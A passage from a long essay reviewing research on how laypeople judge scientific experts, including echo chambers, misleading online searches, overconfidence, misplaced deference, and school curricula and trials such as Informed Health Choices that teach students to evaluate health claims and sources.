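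Nguyen imagines a teenager whose parents and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. She investigates new sources and decides for herself which experts to believe, but she judges them by what she learned as a child, so investigating only takes her further from the truth. To escape, she would have to set aside her beliefs about whom to trust and start again, and she has no obvious reason to. But some people do start again. Derek Black grew up in a white nationalist family and became a young star of the movement's radio, but left the movement after Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish fellow student, kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. Nguyen concludes that outsiders have to earn trust before their evidence can help, but he doesn't claim to know a reliable way to earn it.

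Teaching distrust in advance is sometimes justified. Medical schools warn their students about quacks, and Nguyen says that an anti-Nazi in Germany during the party's rise would have been wise to distrust most people. But members of an echo chamber distrust outsiders simply for being outsiders, whatever their record. One warning sign is that a member can't think of anything an outsider could do to earn her trust.

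### Why imperfect checks can still help

In 2020 the philosopher Johnny Brennan defended what he called a reserved optimism about novices. He thinks Anderson's criteria are much harder to use than she supposes, and that the people who most need them, those who start with the wrong opinion, are the worst at applying them. One of his examples is William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate. Brennan considers Happer a trespasser but asks how a novice could know that. Levy points out that climate science does need physicists, which makes the problem harder.

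Brennan suggests that novices assess themselves as they would assess an expert. A novice might ask, for example, what training she has in the subject and whether she would be embarrassed to change her mind. In an exchange in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Brennan accepted that two critics, Jamie Carlin Watson and Martin Hinton, were right to temper his optimism further.

Still, a check does not have to be very reliable to be useful. Suppose a novice has to choose between a genuine expert and a fake, and goes with whichever person most of her credibility cues favour. If the cues are independent, her chances of choosing the genuine expert are:

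| How often each cue favours the genuine expert | One cue | Three cues | Five cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 72% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 35% | 35% | 28% | 24% |

A novice whose cues are each wrong about a third of the time can therefore be right about three times in four. Real cues overlap, for instance when a university both trains a researcher and employs her, so the gain will be smaller. Nguyen's teenager is in the bottom row because she has learned to read signs of honesty as signs of corruption, and she does worse the more she checks. Brennan's optimism is reasonable for people in the top row, and Levy's pessimism for people in the bottom row, who need better starting points more than extra checks.

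People can also get better at judging whom to trust if they find out who was right. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte fed a large set of real people's probability judgements into a simulation. Its agents began without knowing who the experts were and gave more weight to those who performed better. They learned whom to defer to, and did so faster when they shared reputations. This is more encouraging than Huang's simulation, in which listening to the best performers made scientists less accurate. But such feedback won't help on a cognitive island, where nobody can agree on who performed well.

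### Crediting people who share one's outlook

People also misuse cues that are easy to read. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) described fictional scientists to 1,500 American adults. Each scientist had a relevant doctorate from one major university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers varied what each scientist said in his book and asked participants whether they considered him an expert.

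In one study, when a scientist called climate change an established risk, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to count him as an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, the egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than the individualists to count him as one. Similar patterns appeared for nuclear waste and for laws on carrying concealed guns.

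Some participants may have been less biased than they seem. Someone who already has strong evidence that the climate is warming has some reason to doubt a scientist who says otherwise, just as a patient has reason to doubt a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) raise this objection to many experiments on political reasoning. People with different politics usually start with different factual beliefs, which makes bias hard to separate from ordinary inference. The 27-country experiment on climate consensus also showed that people's outlook does not always stop them from learning what experts think.

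Even a sincere inference can go wrong if it starts from a belief the person never had good grounds for. She can test herself by imagining that the scientist she believes had the same career but reached the opposite conclusion. If his doctorate would then no longer impress her, it wasn't why she believed him.

### Searches that make false stories more believable

Searching online to check a false news story can make people more likely to believe it. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett and colleagues (2024) asked about 3,000 Americans to judge news articles from the previous 48 hours, and compared their answers with those of professional fact-checkers. The half who were encouraged to search online first were 19 percent more likely than the others to rate a false article as true. The researchers found the same effect in four further experiments.

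They also recorded what some participants searched for and what came up. Searching increased belief in false stories mainly among people who got low-quality results. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77 percent of searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Reliable news organisations had little reason to use that phrase, so searching for it mostly led to other people who believed the story. Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, so it was not always harmful.

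People's existing opinions can also affect their searches. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with nearly 10,000 participants. People tended to choose search terms that fitted what they already believed, so someone who thought caffeine was harmful might look up its risks rather than its effects. They changed their minds more when the results covered the subject more broadly. A searcher should be suspicious if every result repeats the story's own wording and none comes from a source she had heard of.

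### Feeling sure too soon

Good explanations risk making readers feel they don't need experts. In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Scharrer and colleagues had laypeople read real science articles, some written for the public and some for experts. After the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgement of them, and felt less need to consult an expert. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler reported in 2021 that easy texts also affected how people judged claims they already had opinions about.

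Writers shouldn't make science harder to read, since people need to understand at least what experts are claiming. But a clear article leaves out most of what makes a question difficult. A reader who feels ready to overrule her doctor after reading one could ask herself what a specialist would want to know that the article didn't mention. If she has no idea, she probably knows little about the subject beyond what the article told her.

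People who reject a scientific consensus are often confident that they understand it. *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light et al., 2022) compared how much people thought they knew with their scores on a true-or-false test. Its five studies covered seven issues, including vaccination and genetically modified food, as well as attitudes to Covid measures. The strongest opponents of the consensus rated their knowledge highest and scored lowest, though this pattern was weaker on politically polarised issues such as climate change.

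These results don't show that overconfidence causes people to reject a consensus. Someone might first reject it for political reasons and then decide she must know a lot about the subject. The least informed people also may not be the most overconfident. Lackner and colleagues (2023) analysed large surveys from Europe and the United States and found that overconfidence and negative attitudes to science were most common among people with intermediate knowledge. A teacher could therefore ask students to rate their understanding before a factual quiz and look for those whose ratings are far above their scores.

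### "Do your own research"

People who distrust experts often tell others to "do your own research", which sounds much like what many teachers say. Levy's *Do your own research!* (2022) argues that when laypeople investigate a question that requires expertise to find out the truth, they are likely to end up knowing less. They may come across misleading evidence that they can't rebut, and either lose a true belief or keep it with less justification. He thinks they would do much better to accept what experts say.

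He wants them to keep reading, because research can help them understand a subject better. His solution is exploratory inquiry, in which a person looks into a question without expecting to be able to confirm the experts' view or refute its rivals. Matheson's Carl did something like this when he read up on climate change.

Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning take up the same slogan in *'Do Your Own Research'*, drawing on psychology as well as philosophy. In an earlier paper, Carmen Sanchez and Dunning (2018) asked people to learn to diagnose a fictional zombie disease from patients' symptoms. At first people were properly cautious, but after a few cases their confidence grew much faster than their accuracy. An amateur who has spent a weekend reading about vaccines may be at this stage. Chinn and Hasell (2023) found that Americans who supported doing their own research tended to trust science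 less and to hold more false beliefs about Covid, though they may have distrusted scientists before they adopted the slogan.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we ask what the person is researching. A parent who tries to settle vaccine safety by reading immunology papers will probably do worse than if she had asked a doctor. If she looks up who employs a speaker, or what other immunologists think of his claims, she gathers evidence she can use. Levy would still warn her that these checks depend on sources she already trusts. Exploratory inquiry also carries a risk, because someone who never expects to find the experts wrong may overlook a real failure. She could reduce this risk by asking another expert about anything that seems wrong.

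### Is trust in scientists too low?

Despite these failures, people generally still trust scientists. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people, whose average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. No country had low trust overall. But people thought better of scientists' ability than of their motives. While 78 percent thought that most scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, 57 percent thought most were honest and only 42 percent thought scientists paid attention to other people's views.

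Polls in the United States show that confidence in scientists fell during the pandemic and then recovered slightly. The Pew Research Center found that 87 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, 73 percent in 2023 and 76 percent in October 2024. In the 2024 poll, the figure was 88 percent for Democrats and 66 percent for Republicans. Trust in doctors and hospitals fell further. Perlis and colleagues (2024) found that the share of American adults with a lot of trust in them dropped from 71.5 percent in April 2020 to 40.1 percent in January 2024.

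Cohen (2025) argues in *Trusting science in the wake of an epistemic crisis* that surveys miss implicit distrust, which people may not know they have. On this view, someone can say she trusts scientists and still ignore public health advice. But behaviour is an imperfect measure too. A person might skip a vaccine because she is afraid of needles or can't take time off work. If we count every refusal as hidden distrust, no survey could show that trust is high.

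These figures can't show whether people trust scientists too little, because that depends on how much trust scientists deserve. If everyone in a country trusted every expert, the country would score 5 out of 5, but its people would be very easy to cheat.

### When people defer too much, and when distrust has grounds

Blind deference can be as dangerous as reflexive contrarianism. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues reported an experiment in which an unfamiliar doctor phoned 22 hospital nurses and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug, twice the maximum daily dose on its label. Twenty-one set out to give the drug, which was a harmless fake, before an observer stopped them. When Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the experiment with a drug that nurses knew well and let them talk to colleagues, only two of 18 went ahead.

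Experts can defer blindly to each other too. In 1980 a medical journal printed a five-sentence letter reporting that only four of 11,882 hospital patients who had received narcotics became addicted. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung et al., 2017) identified 608 later citations of it. About 72 percent of the citing papers used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81 percent didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital, where staff controlled their doses. A doctor reassured by the number of references was relying largely on a single letter.

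Drug companies took advantage of this confidence. In 2007 an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. Honest doctors who believed the company could mislead their patients without knowing it. Cohen describes how the philosopher Lani Watson uses Purdue's role in the opioid crisis to argue that people have a right to information and knowledge, and that others can violate this right.

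In other cases experts deceived people directly. From 1932 to 1972, US Public Health Service doctors studied about 400 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. They misled the men about their condition and left them untreated, even after penicillin had become the standard treatment. Black Americans who became warier of doctors when this came out were responding to real evidence, but their distrust could also harm them. Alsan and Wanamaker (2018), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, estimate that the news reduced life expectancy at age 45 for Black men by up to a year and a half, because some of them avoided medical care. Health services that want these patients back have to show that they have changed.

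Some fields give outsiders milder reasons for caution. Nguyen mentions Daphne Miller's view that a layperson can tell nutrition science is unreliable from how often it reverses itself. This is a fair use of a track record, although news coverage of every new study can make a field look less stable than it is. Checking how often official dietary advice has changed would be better. Cohen thinks much of the distrust in science is justified and cites surveys in which over 60 percent of researchers had failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. In a large cancer biology project, researchers examined 193 experiments and found none that the original scientists had described fully enough to repeat.

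How far distrust should extend depends on what went wrong. A patient who learns about the opioid letter has good reason to ask how long the trials of a new painkiller lasted and who paid for them, but no new reason to refuse a tetanus vaccine.

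## Choosing what to teach

Children start judging whom to trust well before they go to school. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the usual experiment. A child watches two people name familiar objects, such as a ball or a shoe, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The two then give different names for an object the child has never seen. Preschoolers tend to believe the person who was right before. Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris did much of the early work on this preference, which researchers have found in children as young as three.

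*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 88 experiments with three- to six-year-olds. The children clearly favoured people who knew more, but they also responded to social traits. When two people seem equally accurate, young children tend to choose the one with a local accent or the one of their own sex, according to *Development of strategic social information seeking*. They can also be too forgiving of people. In an experiment reported in *Living in a digital ecology*, three- and four-year-olds stopped trusting robots and voice assistants that had made mistakes, but kept trusting humans who had.

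Frank Keil and his colleagues found that young children also sort knowledge by field. In a 2002 study by Donna Lutz and Keil, even three-year-olds had some idea of what a doctor or a car mechanic would know. By four or five, many also expected the doctor to know more about living things and the mechanic to know more about machines, even outside their jobs. In *Should You Ask a Fisherman or a Biologist?* (2004), Judith Danovitch and Keil reported that younger schoolchildren tend to group knowledge by practical goals, and older ones by academic discipline.

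Schools can build on these abilities, but children use them before they can explain them. Sobel and Finiasz reviewed 63 papers on how children choose whom to learn words from. Even the youngest children were selective, but children came to understand later that competence is a reason to trust someone. *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* points out that it is also unclear whether young children notice when several people are repeating the same source. The experiments are easier than real life because the child sees each person's record. A teenager reading about a diet pill usually has no such record, so she needs to learn what else to look at.

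### Teaching students to weigh evidence

The most common approach to science teaching assumes that students who learn to think like scientists will also do so outside school. *Designing learning environments to promote competent lay engagement with science* (Chinn, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) tests this assumption against a well-designed physics unit. In the unit, high-school students drop a single coffee filter and two stuck together from the same height to see which lands first. They build models to explain the result, compare them with other groups' models and eventually agree on one.

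Chinn and colleagues doubt that this would help anyone think about Covid. The coffee filters give clear, consistent results, while most of the evidence on Covid was hard to interpret and reached the public through reports and summaries. Teachers also choose honest, relevant material for their classes, which nobody does for the internet. The biggest obstacle is readers' lack of expertise. To decide whether a chemical that causes liver cancer in rats is dangerous to people, a reader would have to know how similar rat and human livers are and what other studies had found. If there are hundreds of studies, only a specialist can tell whether someone has cited just the ones that support their argument.

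The coffee-filter unit also leaves out whom to trust, how scientists come to agree, and why their methods are reliable. Understanding the science accurately also can't settle a practical decision. Someone who knows exactly how much a flight harms the climate still has to decide whether to fly to visit a sick relative.

In his 1997 paper *Intellectual Independence for Nonscientists*, Stephen Norris questioned the view, common among educators, that school science should enable people to judge scientific claims for themselves. He argued that non-scientists cannot be independent in this way, because they would need the scientists' own knowledge, and that science education has to make room for their dependence on experts.

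Evidence lessons are still useful. Some pupils will become scientists, and the rest can learn to catch simple mistakes, as the father at the vaccine meeting did with Marsh's three cases.

### The competent outsider

Noah Feinstein proposed a different aim in *Salvaging Science Literacy* (2011). He thought school science was producing "marginal insiders", who have spent years being taught concepts and theories but remain on the edge of science. He wanted schools to produce "competent outsiders", who recognise when science matters to something they care about and can get what they need from people who know the science. *Science Education in an Age of Misinformation* (Osborne, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses "competent outsider" more narrowly, for someone who can judge whether a scientific claim comes from a trustworthy source.

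In *Science literacy in the twenty-first century*, Osborne and Allchin (2024) turn this aim into a curriculum. They point out that about 86 percent of American workers have jobs outside science, engineering and related professions, yet school science mainly prepares students for careers in those fields. By their count, the main US science standards list 200 things students should be able to do, and fewer than five are even remotely connected with telling trustworthy scientific information from bogus claims.

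They consider two kinds of knowledge essential for informed trust:

1. How scientists work together to produce reliable knowledge, including how they criticise one another's work and reach a consensus.
2. The major theories of science and the styles of reasoning that scientists use.

A lesson on how scientists work together might follow one study from the grant application to the arguments after publication. Students would learn that a journal's reviewers do not repeat the experiment, so a published paper can still be wrong. They would also learn that open disagreement is normal while research is under way, and that consensus may take decades to form. When they see a claim online, they would first ask who is making it and why, then whether that person has the expertise or authority to say what scientists think. Osborne and Allchin argue that only science teachers can explain what separates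 real signs of scientific expertise from imitations.

Reasoning still has a place in this curriculum. One of the two authors remembers growing copper sulphate crystals in class at age 11. The teacher pointed out that crystals of every size had the same shape, and asked whether the class had noticed that a shop's pile of oranges also keeps its shape as it grows. The children could then picture a crystal as a stack of particles too small to see. Darwin's case for evolution also depended on finding the best explanation for what he observed, but many science lessons teach only controlled experiments.

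#### How much science a source check requires

A student who has never heard of the immune system may not realise that an immunologist is the person to ask about vaccines, and she may not understand the answer. Osborne and colleagues accept that thinking critically in any field takes some expertise in it. They use this to argue against the hope of making everyone intellectually independent, but it also limits how well anyone can check sources without learning some science.

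Osborne and Allchin's second kind of knowledge partly meets this objection. Students who know roughly what cells, genes and energy are can follow an expert's conclusions, even if they can't assess the evidence. But Osborne and Allchin leave open which ideas to keep, and this will be the hardest part to agree on, since they also want to cut existing standards substantially. Politics could also get in the way. A 1998 report by Osborne and Robin Millar led to a similar course in a large minority of UK schools, but the course ended when a new government brought in new standards.

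#### When teaching trust becomes indoctrination

Telling students to trust the scientific consensus can sound like telling them what to think. In 1910, the philosopher John Dewey wanted schools to give students the habit of distinguishing tested beliefs from "mere assertions, guesses, and opinions". Without this habit, he thought, a person was not intellectually educated, however much she knew from hearsay. A course that only handed out a list of approved sources would fail by his standard and leave students unprepared if one of those sources went wrong, as the US Public Health Service did in the Tuskegee syphilis study.

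Teaching becomes indoctrination when it leaves students unable or unwilling to question a belief, whatever the evidence. A teacher can check for this by asking whether a student who used the lesson's methods properly could ever decide against a source the teacher favours. If every example has an honest official and a dishonest crank, students will learn to side with whoever sounds official. The class should therefore also study experts who were wrong, such as the doctors who cited the 1980 letter on opioids or those who dismissed the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Students also need to know why a credential or a consensus is evidence, so they can recognise when it isn't.

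Somebody still has to choose the cases and could choose them unfairly, but this is just as true of lessons on evidence. A teacher who chooses which data a class sees largely decides what the class will conclude, and students who believe they worked it out for themselves may be less likely to notice.

### Practising as scientists and as laypeople

Chinn and colleagues would keep hands-on science but add separate lessons. In the hands-on lessons, students learn why science can be reliable even though scientists disagree, have biases and get angry with each other. In the added lessons, they practise what laypeople do, such as reading websites and talking to doctors.

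The researchers have built a hands-on, eight-lesson unit for biology classes. Students use a computer simulation of an epidemic to compare vaccination, masks and social distancing. In one activity, they rank five pieces of evidence from best to worst, then write a class list of what makes a method good. Later, groups plan their own investigations, use the list to criticise each other's plans, and revise their plans before starting. When two groups get different results, the class looks for the reason. In one case, the first group had run the simulation once and the second had run it five times, so chance could have affected the first group's result much more.

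Teachers also ask why each rule matters. One teacher explained the rule about including all the data by asking students to imagine taking a vaccine and then learning that its developers had ignored a trial in which half the participants died. This builds more trust than telling students that scientists are careful, because it shows them what would go wrong if scientists weren't.

When Chinn and colleagues described the project in 2023, they had planned but not yet developed the lessons in which students act as laypeople. A class might use online sources to find out whether bottled water is safer than tap water in its area. Another might decide what a coastal town should do about rising seas, which requires climate science, local knowledge, and a view about what is worth protecting. These lessons come closest to Feinstein's original idea, and they would fill a gap in Osborne and Allchin's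 curriculum, which is more about whom to believe than about what to do next. But the finished unit covers the part that schools were already better at teaching.

### Looking at one's own biases

A student can examine a claim and its source and still misjudge both because of what she wants to be true. Bielik and Krell (2025), in *Developing and evaluating the extended epistemic vigilance framework*, and again in *Third-hand evaluation of science-related information*, published that December, would have schools teach students to examine themselves too. They distinguish three things a student can evaluate:

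- First-hand evaluation asks how good the claim is.
- Second-hand evaluation asks how credible the source is.
- Third-hand evaluation asks how the person's own biases, experiences and perceptions affect the way she interprets the information.

In experiments, people judged scientists by whether they agreed with them, which suggests that it is worth teaching students to judge experts separately from their conclusions. A class could practise by imagining that an expert had reached the opposite conclusion. In their December position paper, Bielik and Krell call for teacher training, classroom materials and tests that would make such teaching possible.

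A student can know about bias without knowing how much to correct for it, and she may find it much easier to see in other people than in herself. Students who learn a list of biases could end up using the terms to insult their opponents, so teachers would be wise to have them apply the idea to a belief of their own before they apply it to anyone else's.

### Skills or character

All these lessons help only if students bother to use what they learn. Some philosophers therefore want schools to develop intellectual virtues, the traits of good thinkers, such as curiosity, open-mindedness and humility. In a typical lesson, the teacher explains a virtue, describes people who had it, and gives students a chance to practise it.

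Kotzee, Carter and Siegel (2019), in *Educating for Intellectual Virtue*, argue that teaching intellectual virtues gives students too little guidance to be the primary aim of education, the one that should take priority when there isn't time for every aim. They imagine a teacher who wants her class to be intellectually courageous. She tells them about Copernicus, Edward Jenner and Marie Curie, behaves courageously herself and rewards courage, but her students don't come up with a single courageous thought. Telling a student to "think like Curie" doesn't help if the student doesn't know what Curie would have thought. A teacher of critical thinking, by contrast, can show students which steps in their arguments fail and explain why.

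Baehr (2023), in *Educating for Good Thinking*, replies that he and most other defenders of the virtues want them to be only one central aim among several. He also thinks teachers can give much more specific instructions than "be virtuous". They can ask students to check whether each premise of an argument supports the next, or to say what they don't understand before the class moves on. Teachers can also use short routines, such as asking "What makes you say that?" whenever someone gives an opinion.

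*Action Guidance and Educating for Intellectual Virtue* (McKeon and Ferkany, 2023) argues that intellectual virtues and reasoning skills depend on each other. Someone who can't fly a plane can't fly one carefully, because she doesn't know what to watch for. Similarly, a student can't be careful about arguments until she knows how they go wrong. Even then, she still needs the habit of checking them, especially when she likes the conclusion.

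This seems right, and the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Siegel's account of critical thinking includes a "critical spirit", meaning a settled tendency to look for reasons and act on them. Kotzee and colleagues are right that general advice isn't enough for judging experts. Humility might lead a student to look for an expert on vaccines, but she won't learn from it that a speaker's institute could be a website he registered himself. She needs to know how to look that up, and to have done it often enough, including with speakers she agrees with, that she does it without a teacher's prompting.

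### Levy's alternative

Levy doubts that lessons in critical thinking or virtue do much against what he calls bad beliefs, which people hold despite overwhelming contrary evidence that they are well placed to know about. He sees only limited evidence that traditional courses on fallacies and biases improve reasoning outside the classroom. Many researchers blame the difficulty of transferring skills from one setting to another, but Levy blames the idea that people should assess claims alone. He thinks people can check some claims by themselves without special training, and that no training would let them check the hard ones alone. Virtue doesn't solve the problem either, because even intelligent, careful and open-minded people can mistake an unreliable source for a trustworthy one.

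His division between easy and hard claims is too simple. Without teaching, many people might not notice that a drug's success in ten patients proves little if most patients recover anyway, but they could learn to see why. He is more convincing about claims that depend on a large body of research, where a student who has memorised 20 fallacies still can't tell what a study missed.

Levy also thinks educators may overestimate how many people hold the strangest beliefs. He and his colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six conspiracy theories from earlier research and one they had invented, in which the Canadian army was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons. People who said the raccoon story was probably or definitely true endorsed an average of about four of the other six theories, compared with 0.5 among people who rejected it. Over half of those who endorsed the raccoon story also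 agreed both that 5G networks spread the coronavirus and that the virus does not exist. Levy concludes that many of these people did not answer sincerely.

For the classroom, he recommends having students argue in groups. People are poor at finding faults in arguments whose conclusions they accept. For example, most people approve of the argument that all animals need water and dogs need water, so dogs are animals. The mistake is obvious if we replace dogs with oak trees. Someone who wants to reject a conclusion is more likely to spot such a mistake, so a group does better when its members defend different answers. About 10 percent of people working alone solve the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, compared with 70 percent in groups.

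The comparison is less helpful for expert questions. A student who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why her answer is right, but no student can show the rest that a vaccine is safe. A group might do better at noticing that nobody has checked who paid for a study. Levy adds that members need enough shared values to respect each other, so a class bitterly divided over abortion may not be the best place to start.

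He also wants schools to teach a more realistic picture of science, in which fairly ordinary people with mixed motives correct one another's mistakes. A student who believes scientists are selfless geniuses may stop trusting them altogether when she learns that they compete for money and fame. She should also learn that some claims are much more certain than others. Evolution is as well established as the year the First World War ended, while scientists have no agreed explanation of consciousness.

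Finally, he would teach students which cues to use and why. A scientist deserves trust when she reports what her discipline has established through years of criticism, so it doesn't matter much if she fumbles a trick question in a debate. This position is closer to Osborne and Allchin's than his attack on the novice/expert problem might suggest. In that attack, he doubted that novices could use such cues to settle a serious dispute, but students can still learn why the cues are usually worth following.

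#### Students with reasons for distrust

Levy warns that students may not trust the teacher who is telling them whom to trust. Some belong to groups that governments and doctors have treated badly, and they may see school as part of the same system. He suggests explaining that authorities are not all alike, and that most health agencies and universities honestly try to limit political influence on what they say. He also tells teachers to be trustworthy and to show trust in students, for example by assuming, where they can, that a student hasn't cheated. These suggestions are sensible, but teachers can't change how clinics treat their students' families.

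Research on science teaching has paid little attention to this side of trust. For *How science education research journals address (and neglect) trust in science*, Erduran and Cheung searched five leading journals from January 2024 to June 2025. They report that 116 articles mentioned trust or mistrust and only 17 dealt directly with trust in science, though their figures for the individual journals add up to more than 116. Of the 17, six were mainly about knowledge and evidence, three about politics and two about emotion. None examined how to teach trust in science or how to prepare teachers to do it. The search would have missed articles that discussed credibility or expertise without using the word "trust", so it probably understates the work on judging sources.

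Emotions can affect a lesson before anyone looks at a source. Erduran and Cheung mention students who are afraid of genetically modified food, or whose religious beliefs conflict with evolution. A student whose family works in coal mining may hear a lesson on climate scientists' credentials as an attack on her parents. Her teacher could separate what is warming the planet from who should pay to stop it, and let her argue about who pays without having to deny the cause.

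### A sample lesson on masks

One argument can give a class practice in both reasoning and judging sources. Osborne and Allchin discuss the argument that N95 masks can't stop the Covid virus because the virus is much smaller than the holes in the mask. It sounds convincing because a virus particle is about 0.1 micrometres across and the holes are commonly 5 micrometres or more. A teacher could spend two class periods on this argument with 15-year-olds.

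1. Students privately write down how sure they are that the claim is true, and whether they would be pleased or annoyed if it were. Nobody has to share this, because some students may have strong feelings about masks.
2. In groups, half the students defend the argument and half attack it. They list everything that must be true for it to work. The teacher helps them find two assumptions that are easy to miss: that the virus travels alone, and that a mask works like a sieve.
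3. The class decides which parts it can check by reasoning and which parts need an expert. Students can do the division for themselves, but they can't find out how viruses travel by thinking about it.
4. Each group gets three sources: a video in which a retired surgeon makes the claim, a leaflet from a company that sells masks, and an article by a researcher who studies airborne particles. Before reading closely, students search elsewhere for who is behind each one and what other specialists say.
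5. Students return to the argument and explain what, if anything, is wrong with it.

Osborne and Allchin want adults to check the source before looking at the argument. This lesson starts with the argument so that students discover how persuasive a wrong argument can be.

The surgeon has worn masks for 30 years but has never studied how they filter particles. The company profits from selling masks, so students should be cautious about its leaflet without assuming it is false. The researcher works in the right field, and other specialists agree with her explanation. The virus usually travels in droplets much larger than itself. Tiny particles also move randomly, so they tend to hit the mask's fibres and stick. A mask is more like many layers of spider's web than a sieve. Students can confirm part of this from the standard for N95 masks, which requires them to stop at least 95 percent of test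 particles about 0.3 micrometres across, far smaller than the holes in the mask.

The teacher then asks whether schools should require masks during an epidemic. Students can be confident that the argument about the holes fails and still not know how well masks work when people wear them loosely or take them off to eat. Researchers still disagree about how much mask rules reduce infections, and families disagree about how much inconvenience is acceptable. A student who opposes the rule can therefore reject the argument about the holes without changing her mind.

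At the end, each student writes down how sure she is now, which of her reasons she checked, and whose word she took for the rest. A week later, the teacher gives the class the claim that bottled water is safer than the local tap water, this time without telling them what to check.

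## What trials of teaching have found

To test whether lessons on reasoning or judging sources work, researchers usually choose some schools at random to receive them, leave the others to teach as usual, and give students in both groups the same test. They randomise whole schools because students in the same school talk to each other and share teachers. The best-tested of these lessons teach children to reason about health claims. Most trials of lessons on judging sources have been smaller, and few have followed students for long.

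### Teaching children to question health claims

The Informed Health Choices project, run by researchers in East Africa and Norway, teaches students to assess claims about treatments, meaning anything people do to stay well or get better. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) describes the project's first school trial, in 120 primary schools in central Uganda. In 60 of them, teachers attended a two-day workshop and then taught nine 80-minute lessons during one term in 2016. The children, most of them 10 to 12 years old, read a comic and learned 12 principles, for example that one person's recovery is weak evidence that a remedy works, and that a fair test compares similar groups of people.

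The test had 24 multiple-choice questions, two for each principle, and a child who guessed would get about 39 percent right. At the end of the term, children who had taken the lessons averaged 62 percent, and the other children averaged 43 percent. Passing required 13 correct answers, and 69 percent of the taught children passed, compared with 27 percent of the others.

A year later the children took the same test. The taught children's average score had risen to 69 percent, and 80 percent of them passed. The other children had improved more, to an average of 53 percent, and 52 percent of them passed. After adjustment for differences between schools, the gap in average scores had shrunk from 20 points to about 17. The researchers considered whether the untaught children had gained more from practising on the first test, or were catching up as they grew older, but found neither explanation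 convincing.

Many children missed the second test. In schools that hadn't taught the lessons, 45 percent of enrolled children took it, compared with 62 percent in schools that had. The researchers calculated that even if the missing children had differed in the way least favourable to the lessons, the taught children would still have scored about six points higher. Good readers gained most, but children who lacked basic reading skills gained too.

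The test also included two questions on a principle the lessons had left out: someone can get better after a treatment without the treatment being the cause. A year later, 36 percent of the taught children got both right, compared with 27 percent of the others. This suggests the taught children could apply what they had learned to a closely related idea, though the gain was smaller than for most of the principles they had studied.

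### What the lessons say about experts

One of the 12 principles was that an expert's opinion alone is not a reliable basis for deciding whether a treatment helps or harms. Children learned it well, and a year later 68 percent of the taught children answered both questions about it correctly, compared with 43 percent of the others. The taught children learned less about conflicting interests, one of the cues a novice can use to judge an expert. Of them, 47 percent got both questions on that principle right, compared with 37 percent of the others.

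The principle about experts is a good rule for people who write medical guidelines, who should ask for trials and not just opinions. It is harder for a 10-year-old to apply, because a child that age can't read the trials and has to decide whether to believe the nurse. The word "alone" in the principle leaves room for a nurse who is passing on research findings, but a child often can't tell whether she is doing that.

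The researchers applied the principle strictly in the follow-up questionnaire, which asked children what the last treatment claim they had heard was based on and how sure they were that it was true. If a child said the claim was based on what an expert said or on someone's personal experience, the researchers counted only one answer as consistent, which was that she was not very sure because the reason behind the claim was not good. They would therefore have counted a girl's answer as inconsistent if she was very sure that a vaccine prevents measles because a nurse had told her so, even though she had a good reason for a true belief.

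The trial shows that children can learn to apply this principle on a test, but not that they end up with more true beliefs about treatments. That would depend partly on how good their local experts are.

### Secondary schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda

The project later developed ten 40-minute lessons for secondary schools, covering nine principles, none of them about expert opinion. Researchers tested the lessons in 2022 in 244 schools with 11,344 students, whose average age was nearly 16. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) reports the combined results from the three countries. Just after the lessons, 58 percent of the taught students passed, compared with 26 percent of the others. A year later the figures were 53 and 29 percent.

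Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*, report the Kenyan results separately, and Mugisha, Nyirazinyoye and colleagues (2025), in *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*, report those from Rwanda along with the main figures from Uganda. The share of students who passed after a year was:

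| Trial | Had the lessons | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda, primary | 80% | 52% |
| Kenya, secondary | 53% | 32% |
| Rwanda, secondary | 50% | 19% |
| Uganda, secondary | 53% | 33% |

The primary and secondary tests had different questions and pass marks, so a higher pass rate in the first row doesn't mean younger children learned more. The gaps between the two columns are more informative, and all four are large for so little teaching.

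But many students in the secondary trials learned little. A year after the lessons, nearly half of those who had taken them scored below the pass mark of nine right answers out of 18. Only 16 percent got at least 14 right, which the researchers called mastery, compared with 2 percent of the untaught students. Of the teachers who took the test again a year after teaching the lessons, only 73 percent reached mastery.

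The Kenyan researchers suggest several reasons why students forgot some of what they had learned. The principles weren't in the curriculum or the exams, so some students didn't make them a priority. Some also doubted principles that contradicted what they already believed about treatments. The primary lessons took about 12 hours and came with textbooks, while the secondary lessons took about seven and gave students nothing printed to keep. About 27 percent of the secondary students missed the second test, so the one-year results are less certain than the first ones.

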